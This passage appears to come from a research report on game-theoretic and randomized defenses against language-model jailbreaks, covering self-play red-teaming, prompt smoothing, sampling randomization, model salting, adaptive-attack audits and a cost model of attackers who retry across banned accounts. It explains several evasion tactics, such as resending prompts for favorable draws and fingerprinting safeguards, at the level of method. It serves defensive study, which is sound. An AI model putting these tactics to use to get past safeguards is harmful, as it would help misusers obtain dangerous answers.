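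Jain and colleagues said that the program needed more work before the police could use it. According to *Simplifying Urban Network Security Games*, a later double-oracle program, SNARES, solved the game on Mumbai's road network, which has 9,503 junctions and 20,416 road segments.

### Trained models as moves

*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the method to games in which even one best response is too complicated to compute. In its version, called policy-space response oracles (PSRO), each move is a policy, which is a complete way of playing and is usually stored in a neural network. PSRO starts with one policy that acts at random. In each round, it uses reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behavior, to train a new policy against the opponent's current mix of policies. It then simulates the new pairings to estimate their payoffs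 and solves the larger table.

Keeping the old policies matters because the simpler method of training each new policy against only the opponent's latest one can cycle. In rock-paper-scissors, it produces paper, then scissors, then rock, then paper again, and never settles on the equilibrium.

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games*, used PSRO for red-teaming. Each move in their game is the choice of a whole language model, a small one with 3 billion parameters. An attacker model and a defender model hold a three-turn conversation. The first prompt comes from a human-written dataset, and the attacker writes the rest. Another model, trained on people's judgments of safety, scores each reply for harm. The attacker receives that score plus a bonus for varied attacks, and the defender receives the negative of the attacker's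 reward. The result is a mix of models on each side, so a developer using it would draw a defender at random.

Ma and colleagues found that exploitability, the total the two sides could gain by switching to best responses, fell from 6.2 to about 0.8 in 15 rounds. On the human-written prompts, the attack success rate (the share of attempts that produced a harmful reply) fell from 52% to 1%. In the later turns, it ended at about 10%. These prompts were part of the training, so the 1% does not measure success on new ones.

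They also paired models from this process with models trained against a single fixed opponent. Scores above zero mean harmful replies.

| Attacker | Defender | Average harm score |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Trained against that attacker alone | −9.65 |
| Trained against a mix of defenders | Trained against a fixed attacker alone | 7.43 |
| Trained against a fixed defender alone | That defender | 10.02 |
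| Trained against a fixed defender alone | Trained against a mix of attackers | −6.90 |

A defender can therefore look very safe against the attacker she trained with and still lose badly to another. The true exploitability may likewise be much higher than 0.8, because training can find only some of the possible responses.

### One model on both sides

Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, drop the collection of old policies and train one model to play both roles. Their method, Self-RedTeam, works as follows:

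1. The model, as attacker, receives a harmful request or a harmless one that resembles it.
2. It reasons privately and rewrites the request, disguising a harmful one or making a harmless one look suspicious.
3. The same model, as defender, reads the new prompt, reasons privately and replies.
4. A separate judge model decides whether the prompt was harmful, whether the reply was harmful and whether the reply was a refusal.
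5. The defender earns reward for safe replies, for refusing harmful prompts and for answering harmless ones. The attacker gets the opposite, and training updates both roles.

Without the harmless prompts, the defender could win by refusing everything.

The defender in this game has less reason to randomize than the airport guard did, because she replies after reading the prompt, while the guard had to choose a post before the attack. If she always found the best reply, she would gain nothing by randomizing. Randomizing can help only if the models available to her are weak on different prompts, as in the collections that Ma and colleagues built.

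The researchers trained five models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families. Each cell gives the rate before and after training.

| Model | Success of disguised harmful prompts | Success of jailbreaks collected in the wild | Harmless but suspicious-looking prompts answered | Success of X-Teaming, a multi-turn attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 3 billion parameters | 87% → 54% | 52% → 33% | 99% → 97% | 88% → 62% |
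| Qwen, 7 billion | 86% → 49% | 39% → 22% | 99% → 98% | 88% → 80% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 74% → 37% | 22% → 11% | 99% → 97% | 76% → 66% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 68% → 21% | 54% → 24% | 98% → 94% | — |
| Llama, 8 billion, safety training removed | 99% → 24% | 94% → 40% | 99% → 81% | — |

In a talk on this work, *Multi-agent RL for Provably Robust LLM Safety*, Jaques (2025) cites a decrease of up to 95% in harmful outputs and a 5% increase in refusals. The 95% matches the result for the ordinary Llama model on undisguised harmful requests, whose success rate fell from 6.3% to 0.3%. Liu and colleagues report average improvements of 33% to 45% on the tests of harmful prompts, depending on the model.

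With the largest Qwen model, training on a fixed set of attacks reduced the success rate of disguised prompts from 74% to 51%, while self-play, in which the attacker adapts, reduced it to 37%. Self-play also kept the attacks varied. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86% of its attacks, while under self-play no tactic accounted for more than 30%.

### What the guarantee assumes

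Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium of the game, the defender replies safely to every prompt. The defender scores −1 for an unsafe reply and between 0 and 1 for a safe one. If some prompt got an unsafe reply, the attacker could send only that prompt and keep the defender's score at −1, so the defender's equilibrium score would have to be −1. But the defender could score at least 0 by refusing every prompt, so this could not be an equilibrium.

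The proof still works if the equilibrium is only approximate. If neither side can gain more than ε by switching strategies, the defender's average score on any prompt is at least −2ε. Establishing ε is difficult because the attacker could switch to any prompt that anyone could write. Showing that no prompt would help the attacker amounts to showing that there is no jailbreak, which the theorem was supposed to prove. Training cannot show this, and the researchers state that the theorem does not guarantee that training reaches an equilibrium.

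The proof relies on a defender that can fall back on refusing everything, but the actual training penalizes refusals of harmless prompts. Liu and colleagues interpret some of their extra rewards as limits on which strategies are allowed, including a rule that the defender must not refuse harmless queries, and they say the theorem still applies. Under that rule, however, the proof needs a defender that can refuse harmful prompts and answer harmless ones without confusing the two, which a real model may not be able to do. "Safe" also means safe according to the judge model. To address this, Liu and colleagues tested with other judges, and the gains remained.

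Finally, the proof assumes that the defender always gives the same reply to a given prompt, whereas language models usually draw their replies at random. If the equilibrium score is 0, the equilibrium permits a prompt that gets a perfect answer half the time and an unsafe one the other half, because its average score is also 0. An attacker could resend that prompt until it gets an unsafe answer. *MAGIC* (2026) uses a stricter condition, subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires the defender to give the best reply to every possible prompt, including those the attacker is not expected to send. This condition rules out such a mix of replies whenever a better safe reply exists, but it is even harder to achieve in training.

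Other recent papers vary how the attacker and defender are trained. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) also uses one model for both roles, with opposite rewards based on a judge's score from 1 to 5. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) trains two separate models and keeps the attacker for testing other models. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) gives the attacker a head start in training so that the defender does not dominate. A weak attacker would make the game look settled before stronger attacks had been found.

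*GPT-Red* (2026) describes preliminary runs with one defender model, followed by training an attacker against a varied collection of defenders that all learn at the same time. It reports that self-play improves "held-out defender robustness", presumably on tests kept out of training, and calls self-play the most scalable way to make language models more robust.

### Human attackers and moves outside the game

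Jaques argues that as the defender patches each attack, the attacker must find new ones and eventually covers the whole space of attacks. If so, a trained defender should also withstand people who have never seen the game. Liu and colleagues' results provide two partial tests of this claim, and neither supports its strong version.

The jailbreaks collected in the wild are the closest thing to human attacks in the evaluation. They still succeeded against the trained models 11% to 40% of the time, even though they were older prompts that nobody had adapted to those models. Self-play was not clearly better than training on fixed attacks at stopping them. When the largest Qwen model got extra training to preserve its conversational ability, the success rates were 10.6% with self-play and 10.4% with fixed attacks. Without that extra training, self-play did better, 4.0% against 12.2%, but the model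 became much worse at following ordinary instructions.

The other test is X-Teaming, an automated attack in which one model plans a conversation over several turns. Self-RedTeam trains only on single prompts and replies, so these conversations lie outside its game, and the attacks still succeeded 62% to 80% of the time. Training on conversations, as Ma and colleagues did, would bring such attacks inside the game. But a person can also try other moves that the training left out and, unlike an old prompt, can adapt to the finished model. Liu and colleagues did not test against live human attackers, so their results don't show how well the models would resist them.

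A developer can also use people as an oracle. When someone finds a jailbreak that the trained attacker missed, the developer adds it to the set of attacks and trains again. She still incurs some regret, as the rangers did, because each new attack works until she has trained against it.

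## Randomized safeguards in language models: proposals and tests

Some researchers have tried varying the system instead of retraining the model against each new jailbreak. *Jailbreaker in Jail* (Chen, Paliwal and Yan, 2023) varies which model answers. *FlexLLM* (Chen, Guo and Yan, 2024) varies the settings that control how a model picks its words. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) makes random changes to copies of the user's prompt. *Locking it down* (Vörös) presents "LLM salting", a method from the security company Sophos that alters each deployed copy of a model.

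| System | What varies | Attacks in the test | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Jailbreaker in Jail* | The model whose answer the user gets | State-of-the-art adversarial queries | 37.5% → 0% |
| *FlexLLM* | Sampling settings and system prompt, for every reply | Prompts from an earlier study, which did not target this defense | 33% → 15% on the most vulnerable of five models |
| *SmoothLLM* | Characters in several copies of the prompt | Four published attacks, plus adaptive versions of one | Near zero for two of the four |
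| LLM salting | The model's internal refusal direction, once per deployment | 300 jailbreaks that always worked on the unaltered model | 100% → 2.75% and 1.35% on two models |

None of these groups develops a leading chatbot. FlexLLM and salting were tested on models with about 7 billion parameters, such as Vicuna and Llama 2, which are far weaker than current models. The percentages are therefore mostly of historical interest, but questions about the designs apply to any model.

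### Drawing a model or its settings

The system in *Jailbreaker in Jail* randomly selects among the answers of several models, and a separate model filters out unsafe or unresponsive ones. The attack success rate fell to 0%, and refusals fell from 50% to 0%. Both figures are for the whole system, so they do not show how much the random choice contributed. A filter that caught every unsafe answer would reduce the attack success rate to 0% even if the same model always answered.

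As with image classifiers, choosing a model at random does harm if some of the models are much weaker than others. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of defenses that act on the user's input, found that the choice of model mattered more than the choice of defense. Even with no defense, at most 11% of single-prompt attacks succeeded against each of Gemma 4, OLMo-3.1, Qwen 3.6 and DeepSeek-r1. Attacks that extended over several turns succeeded 75.7% of the time against DeepSeek-r1 and 5% against OLMo-3.1. A defender who picked one of these two models with equal probability for each conversation would face a success rate of about 40%, so she should always use OLMo-3.1.

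FlexLLM keeps one model and varies how it picks words. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every token, then draws one. A higher temperature flattens the probabilities, so unlikely tokens come up more often. Top-k limits the draw to the k most likely tokens, and top-p limits it to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

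Chen, Guo and Yan observed that each model resists jailbreaks better under some settings than under others. Their program tests 3,990 combinations of settings (19 temperatures, 7 values of top-p, 6 of top-k and 5 length limits) on a set of harmful prompts and turns the results into probabilities for choosing among the combinations. For each reply, it draws one combination and one of several versions of the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives the model. A company that rents a model over the internet can do this without access to the model's internals.

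The table compares attack success rates for FlexLLM, for a single fixed setting, and for a setting drawn at random for each reply. Each rate is an average over four attacks.

| Model | One fixed setting | Random setting each time | FlexLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guanaco | 5% | 5.5% | 0% |
| Vicuna | 11.5% | 13% | 2.5% |
| Dolphin | 50.5% | 49% | 14.5% |
| Llama 2 | 2.5% | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| Falcon | 10.5% | 3.5% | 2.5% |

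Falcon was the only model on which drawing settings at random was clearly better than keeping one setting. On the other models, FlexLLM's advantage must come mainly from its choice of settings and system prompts. A defender could get much of that advantage without randomizing, by finding the safest setting and prompt and keeping them. The random draw might still help against an attacker who had studied the fixed choice, but the comparison did not include such an attacker.

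Some of the paper's other results are unreliable. Chen, Guo and Yan say that FlexLLM cut attack success from 74% to as little as 0%, but 74% was the success rate against a competing defense. With no defense, the rate was 10%. Their published algorithm also gives less weight to settings under which the model refused harmful prompts, which is the reverse of what a defender wants.

One of the FlexLLM tests includes an attacker who looks for the settings that suit each jailbreak. On the undefended Dolphin model, this raised the success rate of one attack from 6% to 38%. The figures for FlexLLM do not change, which the researchers present as a strength. But another table lists the same four figures in the same order, even though its attacks are in a different order, so the column was evidently copied.

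The rise from 6% to 38% suggests a risk in drawing settings at random, since an attacker who resends a prompt will eventually get settings that suit him. Chen, Guo and Yan cite earlier work in which attackers got past a fixed sampling strategy by querying the model repeatedly.

### Changing the prompt and taking a vote

SmoothLLM adapts randomized smoothing from images to text. It targets jailbreaks in which a program adds a string of characters to a harmful request. Robey and colleagues found that, for some kinds of random change, altering 10% of a string's characters reduced its success rate to below 1%.

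The defense works as follows:

1. It makes N copies of the prompt and randomly changes a fixed percentage of the characters in each.
2. The model answers every copy.
3. A judge decides which answers are harmful.
4. If more than half are harmful, the user gets one of the harmful answers. Otherwise the user gets one of the others.

Let α be the chance that the changes to a copy break the jailbreak. The defense holds if at least half of the copies break, which happens with probability

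Σ (from t = ⌈N/2⌉ to N) of C(N, t) × α^t × (1 − α)^(N − t),

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. The attacker's chance of success is 1 minus this.

| Number of copies | 1 | 3 | 5 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's success if α = 0.8 | 20% | 10% | 6% | 1% |
| Attacker's success if α = 0.4 | 60% | 65% | 68% | 75% |

Voting across randomized copies of a prompt makes the more likely result even more likely, so it helps the defender if a jailbreak usually fails on a single copy and the attacker if it usually succeeds. With many copies, voting also removes most of the randomness. The same prompt gets nearly the same treatment every time, so an attacker gains less by resending it than against a single random draw.

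Robey and colleagues calculate α by assuming that a string fails exactly when at least k of its characters change. This may be a fair approximation for machine-made strings, but a model can often understand ordinary sentences despite typos. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) describes character changes as giving moderate protection against jailbreaks written in sentences, with an unfavorable loss of normal performance. It instead proposes changes that preserve a prompt's meaning.

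Robey and colleagues report that SmoothLLM also resists string attacks adapted to the defense. But an attacker who knows about the vote can use a different kind of attack.

### A different copy for each customer

Salting is meant to stop attackers who develop one jailbreak and reuse it against every company that runs the same model. Vörös compares this to an old attack on passwords, in which a thief computes the scrambled forms of many passwords in advance and looks for them in any stolen password file. Adding a different random string, or salt, to each password makes the precomputed list useless.

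Earlier research had found a direction in a model's activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) that is tied to refusing. Vörös's method, called salting, retrains the model to keep refusing harmful prompts while penalizing activations that point in that direction. On Llama 2, 2.75% of the jailbreaks still worked after salting, compared with about 40% to 60% after ordinary retraining or a change to the system prompt. The salted models did as well as the originals on a test of general knowledge.

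All 300 jailbreaks came from the unsalted models, so the test measures reuse by an attacker who does not know about the salt. It does not measure how hard it is to build a new jailbreak against a salted copy, or whether jailbreaks built against one salted copy work on another.

Password salts protect because each one is random, but the penalty Vörös describes has no random component. It pushes every copy away from the same original direction, and he suggests that this inverts the direction. Two companies that salted the same model might therefore end up with similar copies. Testing jailbreaks from one salted copy on another would show whether salting gives each customer a different target.

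### Attackers who know the defense

*AlcaTRAz* (2026) presents a defense that transforms prompts. It distinguishes an attacker who is unaware of the defense from one who knows it exists but not which rule it applies. The experiments directly test the defense only against the unaware attacker, although moving-target defenses have to withstand attackers who know about them.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested how well 12 defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection hold up when attackers adapt. In prompt injection, a third party plants instructions in text that the model reads. Most of the original evaluations had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers used gradient methods, reinforcement learning, automated search and a contest with more than 500 human participants, choosing the attack most likely to work against each defense.

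| Kind of defense | Attack success with adaptive attacks |
|---|---|
| Instructions added to the prompt (3 defenses) | Above 95% for all three |
| Training on known attacks (3) | 96%, 100%, and every case tested |
| Separate filters (4) | Above 90% for three, 71% for the other |
| Checks that rely on a secret (2) | 95% for one, every case tested for the other |

None of the four randomized systems was among the 12. The closest of the 12 is MELON, which runs the model a second time with a hidden substitute request and raises an alarm if the model takes the same actions both times. Automated search beat it 76% of the time without knowing how it worked and 95% of the time with full knowledge, so keeping the method secret reduced attack success by 19 percentage points. A fresh random draw is a better secret because an attacker can't learn it by reading the code. But the 76% shows that vulnerability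 overlap can still be a problem, since an attacker may not need the secret if the same attack works regardless of what is hidden.

Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether each defense could be beaten, not how long that would take, so they gave their attackers large computing budgets and gave the search program access to the filters' confidence scores. Their results therefore do not rule out that a randomized safeguard slows attackers down, which is often the only goal of a moving-target defense. On a subset of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants, taken together, succeeded every time.

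A defender with several safeguards can also run them all instead of choosing one at random. Against a single prompt, running two filters together is always at least as safe as choosing randomly between them, because a prompt that can get past only one filter succeeds half the time under the random choice and never when both run. Running both takes more computing and leads to more refusals of harmless prompts. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) treats such a stack as an ensemble and sets out when combining safeguards is worthwhile. Its figures all come from attackers who know the defense, except for one safeguard, for which the budget did not allow an adaptive attack. Nasr and colleagues found that their attacks still got through several filters combined.

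### Games written for jailbreaking

*Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (Han and Zhu, 2025) models a conversation as a game with several turns. In each turn the defender commits to a response (accept, refuse or redirect), and the attacker sees it and chooses the next prompt. A jailbreak gives the attacker 1 and the defender −1. If the conversation ends safely or the defender blocks it, both get 0.

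The game can show why a reply that looks safe may be a mistake, since redirecting a request can give the attacker material for a better follow-up. But the defender has no reason to randomize in this game, because both players see every earlier move. Refusing every prompt is also optimal under the payoffs, because a refusal scores as well as a helpful answer.

Han and Zhu propose a "Purple Agent" that simulates an attacker exploring variations on the current conversation and blocks the dangerous ones. Their test for success, a local ε-equilibrium, requires that the attacker's average success over nearby prompts exceed his current result by at most ε. A conversation can pass this test even if an attacker could find a jailbreak by trying every nearby prompt. For example, if one nearby prompt in 200 works, the average is 0.005 and the conversation passes with ε = 0.01.

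*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Attacks on Large Language Models via Compositional Skills* (ICML 2026) studies attackers who hide their intent by combining skills such as role-playing and metaphor. It derives a best-response attack and a provably optimal defense, but finds that the game inherently favors the attacker, so even the optimal defense can still lose often. The attacker has the advantage because skills can be combined in more ways than a defender can monitor. Ten skills allow 1,023 combinations, and twenty allow more than a million. A practical version of the attack outperformed existing methods across several models and benchmarks, which supports the analysis of the attacker's side but does not test the optimal defense.

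### When the attacker sends the same request as an honest user

*Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs* (2026) considers requests with both good and bad uses. A report on a software flaw can help an authorized tester fix it or an intruder exploit it. The safeguard must decide before anyone uses the answer, and an intruder can send the tester's exact words, claim the same purpose and answer follow-up questions the same way.

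The argument assigns each possible answer a value to the honest user and a value to the attacker. Suppose the values are these:

| Answer | Value to the tester | Value to the intruder |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0 | 0 |
| Advice on fixing the flaw | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| Explanation of the cause | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Complete working exploit | 1 | 0.95 |

The defender wants the tester to get an average value of at least q. Let Γ(q) be the lowest average value the intruder can get under this constraint if both receive answers from the same random mix. For q = 0.85, the best mix is half explanations and half exploits, so Γ(0.85) = 0.625. Mixing only refusals and exploits would give the intruder about 0.81.

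By the theorem, if an intruder can copy the honest tester's behavior, no safeguard can do better than Γ(q), even if it asks questions or randomizes its decisions. An intruder who copies the tester produces the same conversation record and so gets the same mix of answers. Any mix worth q to the tester is worth at least Γ(q) to the intruder. The defender can achieve exactly Γ(q) by ignoring the conversation and giving everyone the best mix. Randomizing lets her reach values between those of two answers, but it treats the intruder and the tester alike.

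If every answer that helps the tester also helps the intruder at least a little, Γ(q) is positive whenever q is. This leads to the paper's trilemma, which is that a system cannot simultaneously give useful answers, guarantee that its help to attackers stays below Γ(q), and remain open to people without a trusted credential. Avoiding the trilemma requires evidence that attackers cannot copy and that predicts how the person will use the answer.

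The result is narrower than the title suggests. It concerns the worst case, in which an attacker imitates honest users perfectly, and it measures help rather than the harm that follows. It also does not apply to requests with no legitimate use, which a defender can refuse without denying help to honest users. Many jailbreak tests use such requests, so a safeguard could in principle pass all of those tests while the trilemma still applied to requests about software flaws.

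### Rules after a break and limits on attempts

A system can change after each successful attack instead of at random. Hu and Hooi (2026), in *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, describe a system that starts with no rules. A judge model scores each answer for harm from 1 to 10. If the score is 7 or more, the system writes a rule about the form of the jailbreak rather than its topic. It applies up to two matching rules to each later prompt, and the protected model does not need retraining.

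Hu and Hooi report that this substantially reduced attack success across four families of jailbreaks and several models without increasing refusals of harmless prompts. It also held up against an adaptive attack that combined forms to avoid triggering the rules. However, the system writes no rule when it classifies a prompt as harmless, so it cannot learn from a jailbreak that looks entirely innocent.

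A defender can also limit the number of attempts an attacker gets. Lakera's *Gandalf the Red* (2025) draws on a game in which players try to make a model reveal a password. The defenses often stopped players on their first attempt, but players eventually got past every one. Lakera found that blocking users after, for example, four suspicious prompts made the system much more secure with little effect on usability, and that combining different defenses helped a great deal. The second finding contrasts with the result of Nasr and colleagues, whose attackers had far more resources than a casual player.

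Lakera sells security products for language models. Its players risked nothing by being caught. A limit on suspicious prompts depends on recognizing them, which is hard when the attacker imitates an honest user. It also depends on making it hard to start over, because an attacker who can open another account gets another four suspicious prompts.

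## A worked model: mixing safeguards against a jailbreaker who can retry

A small model can show how much a limit on attempts protects a language model from an attacker who opens new accounts. This model is a simplification made for this report from parts explained earlier, not a published result. It has four quantities: the attacker's chance of success per attempt (v), the chance that the provider bans the account after a failed attempt (b), the price of an attempt (q) and the price of a new account (B).

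### Retries, bans and the price of a success

Suppose the defender draws one of three safeguards for each prompt, and the attacker has three jailbreaks, each of which beats exactly one safeguard. Then v is 1/3, by the covering argument for rotating servers. If the attacker can retry without penalty and attempts are independent, at least one of ten attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (2/3)¹⁰, or about 98%. On average the attacker needs three prompts instead of one, which hardly matters to him.

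Now let the provider ban accounts. Let S be the chance that he succeeds before losing his account. Either he succeeds at once, or he fails, keeps the account and is back where he started, so S = v + (1 − v)(1 − b)S. Solving for S gives

S = v / (v + (1 − v)b).

An attacker who replaces each banned account makes 1/v attempts per success on average. Of these, (1 − v)/v fail, and a share b of the failures cost him an account. His expected cost of a success is therefore

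(q + bB(1 − v)) / v.

The table uses v = 1/3, an attempt that costs 10 cents and two possible prices for an account.

| Chance of a ban after a failure | Success per account | Cost of a success if an account costs $0.30 | Cost if an account costs $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | $0.30 | $0.30 |
| 0.1 | 83% | $0.36 | $4.30 |
| 0.5 | 50% | $0.60 | $20.30 |
| 1 | 33% | $0.90 | $40.30 |

With 30-cent accounts, even a ban after every failure only triples the jailbreaker's cost. With $20 accounts, almost all of the cost comes from bans. Bans also make lowering v more valuable. At b = 0.5 and B = $20, cutting v from 1/3 to 1/100 raises the cost from about $20 to $1,000.

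Bans do nothing against a universal jailbreak, one that works whatever safeguard the defender draws. In that case v is 1, so the jailbreaker never fails and each success costs him only q.

The attacker gives up if a success is worth less to him than it costs. The formula includes a cost of B for losing the account he already has. If he must buy his first account, the cost rises by B. If he already has an account and no other use for it, he will keep trying until the provider bans him, as long as v times the value of a success exceeds q. At b = 0.5, half of such attackers succeed before they lose the account. High account prices stop attackers from buying replacements, but don't stop them from using the accounts they already have.

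### A fresh draw for each prompt or one for each account

The defender could instead draw a safeguard once per account and keep it. The attacker can then try his three jailbreaks in turn, and one of them is certain to work if he keeps the account long enough. The first works a third of the time. He reaches the second only if he survives one possible ban, and the third only if he survives two. At b = 0.5 his chance of success is

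(1 + 0.5 + 0.25) / 3 = 0.583,

compared with 0.5 when the defender draws afresh for each prompt.

That comparison assumes the attacker has all three jailbreaks. An attacker who has copied only one from a forum does better under fresh draws, because resending it can help, as it can against a randomized image classifier.

| Jailbreaks he has | Fresh draw, b = 0.5 | Fixed draw, b = 0.5 | Fresh draw, b = 0.1 | Fixed draw, b = 0.1 |
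|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 50% | 33% | 83% | 33% |
| Two | 50% | 50% | 83% | 63% |
| Three | 50% | 58% | 83% | 90% |

The fixed draw is therefore better against attackers with one borrowed jailbreak but worse against those with a full set. It is much worse if the attacker needs many answers, because a jailbreak that works once on an account keeps working there. At b = 0.5, an attacker with three jailbreaks gets five harmful answers from one account 58% of the time under the fixed draw and 3% (0.5⁵) under fresh draws.

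A third option is to tie the draw to the account and the exact text of the prompt, so that resending a prompt repeats the same draw but a different prompt gets a new one. An attacker who sends each of his three jailbreaks once then succeeds 48% of the time, and an attacker with only one jailbreak succeeds 33% of the time. But he can get a new draw by adding a space to the prompt, which brings his success rate back to the 50% of the fresh draw.

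### When the attacker knows the draw, or shares what he finds

Refusals from different safeguards may be worded differently or arrive at different speeds. Under a fixed draw, an attacker who can recognize the safeguard from its first refusal needs at most two attempts, and at b = 0.5 he succeeds two-thirds of the time. If he can identify it with a harmless message, he succeeds every time. Under fresh draws, knowing which safeguard handled the last prompt doesn't help him predict the next one. This favors drawing separately for each prompt, unless the defender can make the safeguards indistinguishable to the attacker.

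Once a jailbreak is published, anyone can use it. If the defender always uses one safeguard, the first post of a jailbreak that beats it gives every reader a v of 1. If she picks one of three at random for each prompt, that post gives readers a v of 1/3, and further jailbreaks that each beat only one of the other two leave v unchanged. Only a prompt that beats all three raises everyone's v to 1. Finding such a prompt may take a lot of work, but the people who would use it can share that work.

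Published jailbreaks also reach the defender. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer who pays for reported jailbreaks, buys others on black markets and retrains the safeguards every 24 hours. In the simulation, the risk passes the developer's limit three months after a universal jailbreak suddenly becomes available. The developer has time to respond because the simulated harm takes an attacker weeks or months of work. The inputs are illustrative, and Clymer and colleagues say their method probably fails for harms that need only a few answers.

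### Running every safeguard instead of drawing one

The advantage of running two filters over drawing one of them extends to any number of safeguards. Suppose a prompt gets past safeguard i with probability a_i, and the defender draws safeguard i with probability p_i. The prompt then succeeds with probability

p_1 a_1 + p_2 a_2 + … + p_n a_n.

This is an average of the a's, so it is at least as large as the smallest of them. If the defender runs all the safeguards and any one can block, the prompt must get past even the one that is hardest for it, so its chance of getting through is at most the smallest a. Stacking therefore never lets a prompt through more often than drawing does, whether or not the safeguards fail independently.

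Stacking the safeguards is also at least as good as drawing one per account when the attacker can retry. Any prompt that gets past the whole stack would also have got past whichever safeguard the account had under a fixed draw, so v is no higher under stacking. A lower v reduces success per account and raises the cost of a success. In the example with three jailbreaks, stacking reduces v from 1/3 to 0. The two arrangements are equally good only if the attacker's best prompt beats every safeguard equally often.

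Picking one safeguard at random is therefore worthwhile only if something prevents the defender from running them all. The proof applies to filters and other checks that can each block an answer, but not to a choice among several models, since the user normally gets an answer from only one.

The computing required is one possible obstacle, but a weaker one than it used to be. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's system for blocking help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The first classifier checks every exchange and needs very little computing because it uses numbers the model already computes. It passes about 5.5% of exchanges to a larger classifier, and the system combines the two scores. This takes 3.5% of the computing that the previous generation of classifiers needed. The two classifiers' errors were also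 less alike than those of two separate language models trained as classifiers, so combining them worked better.

The second classifier checks only the prompts that the first, lightweight one scores as suspicious enough, so this is not a full stack. A company that uses a model through an API generally cannot read its internal activations, so it would have to pay for separate filters.

### The price in false refusals

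Suppose each of three filters wrongly refuses 1% of harmless prompts, and the filters tend to refuse different prompts. The attacker again has one jailbreak for each filter.

| Arrangement | Harmless prompts refused | Attacker's chance per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| One filter, always the same | 1% | 1 |
| One filter, drawn at random | 1% | 1/3 |
| Any two filters | 2% | 0 |
| All three filters | 3% | 0 |

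A defender who can accept no more than 1% of false refusals can draw one filter at random, or she can loosen all three so that each refuses only a third of a percent of harmless prompts, and run them together. Let m be the share of attacks that a loosened filter misses among those it used to catch. A jailbreak built for one filter then has to get past the other two, which it does with probability m² if their misses are independent, and m if they always miss the same attacks. The loosened stack beats the random draw if m is below 58% in the first case, or below 33% in the second, so the defender has to measure m before deciding to mix. If the filters mostly refuse the same harmless prompts, running all three at their original strictness refuses little more than 1%, and she has no reason to mix.

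False refusals also limit how readily a provider can ban people. Cunningham and colleagues' system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Suppose an honest user sends 1,000 prompts a year at that false refusal rate, and each refusal has a one-in-four chance of leading to a ban. About 12% of such users lose their accounts within the year, while an attacker with v = 1/3 succeeds on 67% of his accounts.

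A provider that instead bans users at the third refusal stops attackers about as well, with 70% of their accounts succeeding, but bans only 1.4% of honest users. Counting refusals works better because honest users rarely get three wrong refusals in a year, whereas attackers collect refusals quickly. Lakera's rule of blocking users after several suspicious prompts has the same advantage, but it would be more likely to block a toxicologist, whose ordinary questions may look suspicious every week.

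### What is known about v, b, q and B

**Success per attempt.** Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, combined 67 known jailbreak techniques at random into 1,000 candidates and tested them in mid-2026 on models from four companies. They called a candidate universal if it worked on at least 75% of harmful requests in one of five areas, such as explosives or cyberattacks. Of the 1,000 candidates, 63 (6.3%) were universal against Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI), 18 (1.8%) against Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google), and none against Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) or GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI), though zero in 1,000 still allows a true rate of up to about 0.3%. An experienced tester also put together 500 candidates by hand, of which 385 (77%) were universal against Grok 4.5 and 231 (46%) against Gemini 3.1 Pro, so v depends heavily on the attacker.

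Cunningham and colleagues report that paid testers found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts against hardened safeguards, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the previous generation. At the old rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time, so the improvement is likely but not certain.

Treating all these attempts as equal also makes v look too small. The one success took 30 hours, or roughly 3,400 attempts at the testers' average pace. With q = $0.10, b = 0.1 and B = $0.30, the formula gives a cost of about $26,000 if v is one in 198,000 and about $440 if v is one in 3,400. Neither figure includes the attacker's time.

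Timm and colleagues put the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak at about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The average is total spending divided by the number of jailbreaks found, which puts total spending at about $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini. Each search took at least 40,000 attempts, so an attempt cost at most about 9 cents for Grok and 13 cents for Gemini.

They also estimate a thrifty attacker's cost by multiplying the price per attempt, the number of candidates he tries and the number of attempts per candidate. He tests each candidate on eight requests and runs the full check only on those that pass. The estimate leaves out the cost of replacing banned accounts. For Grok 4.5, the search took at least 635 attempts per universal jailbreak found. If a tenth of these had led to a ban, the attacker would have needed about 64 more accounts per jailbreak, adding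 about $19 at 30 cents per account or $1,270 at $20 per account.

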